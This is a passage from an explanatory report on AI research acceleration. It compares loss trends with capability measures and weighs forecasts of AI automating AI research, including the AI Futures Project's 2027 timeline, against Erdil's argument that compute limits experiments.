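According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. This forecast is about the next change in the trend, and is weak evidence about what caused the current one.

Loss also doesn't capture much of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve in December and pointed out that the measure doesn't account for reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but Lorica gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. If those scores are on Epoch's index, the difference is about a year and a half of progress at the recent rate. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) estimates that the capabilities of open-weight reasoning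 models at a fixed loss rose 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier (95% interval: 35% to 75%).

The break in the loss trend is also missing from two broad measures of capability, Epoch's index and one of METR's own. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), on the Swedish site Techkoll, reports on a METR note of December 5 about this mismatch. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. Until this is settled, a sevenfold acceleration in loss does not establish that anything else accelerated as much.

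### How soon AI might automate AI research

The AI Futures Project drew the boldest conclusion from METR's visit to Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from the doubling and the 80% that progress is now about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. (An increase of 0.9, four fifths of it due to AI, gives 1.72.) This is five months ahead of their scenario, *AI 2027*. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. By this they mean roughly an AI that a company would rather have, working without human researchers, than the best human researchers in the world working without AI. Before this update, the author who expected this soonest had given even odds of it happening before 2029. They also put the chance that AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to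 65%.

The forecast relies on better AI speeding up research, which then produces better AI sooner. Cotra notes that a naive extrapolation of this leads to superintelligence within a year. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but its analysis of the bottlenecks is redacted. The forecast therefore depends heavily on a single estimate from one company, whose public range goes as low as 1.1.

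Before this evidence appeared, forecasts from similar models were more cautious. In February 2026, Kwa published a model with only eight parameters that predicted AI would do 99% of AI research and development in around 2032.

Ege Erdil's 2025 essay for Epoch AI, *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, argued that the wait would be much longer. It argued that research needs computing power for experiments as well as labour, so a shortage of computing power would soon limit a large supply of automated researchers. It also argued that AI systems still lacked abilities that most jobs require and that would take far more computing power to develop. Some of those gaps have closed faster than most people expected in 2025, but the argument about experiments doesn't depend on how capable the researchers are.

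Much of the disagreement is about whether labour can replace computing power. Cotra's calculation assumes that it can to some extent, with ten times the labour on the same machines giving about three times the progress in methods. If every idea instead needs a fixed amount of experiment, Amdahl's law applies, and extra labour can't double progress in methods when experiments take up half the time. A doubling of overall progress that was really due to AI would therefore count against the strictest version of Erdil's bottleneck, which is why the 80% matters so much to both sides. A laboratory could test this directly by doubling one group's computing power and another group's number of agents, then comparing how much each group improved the same training recipe.
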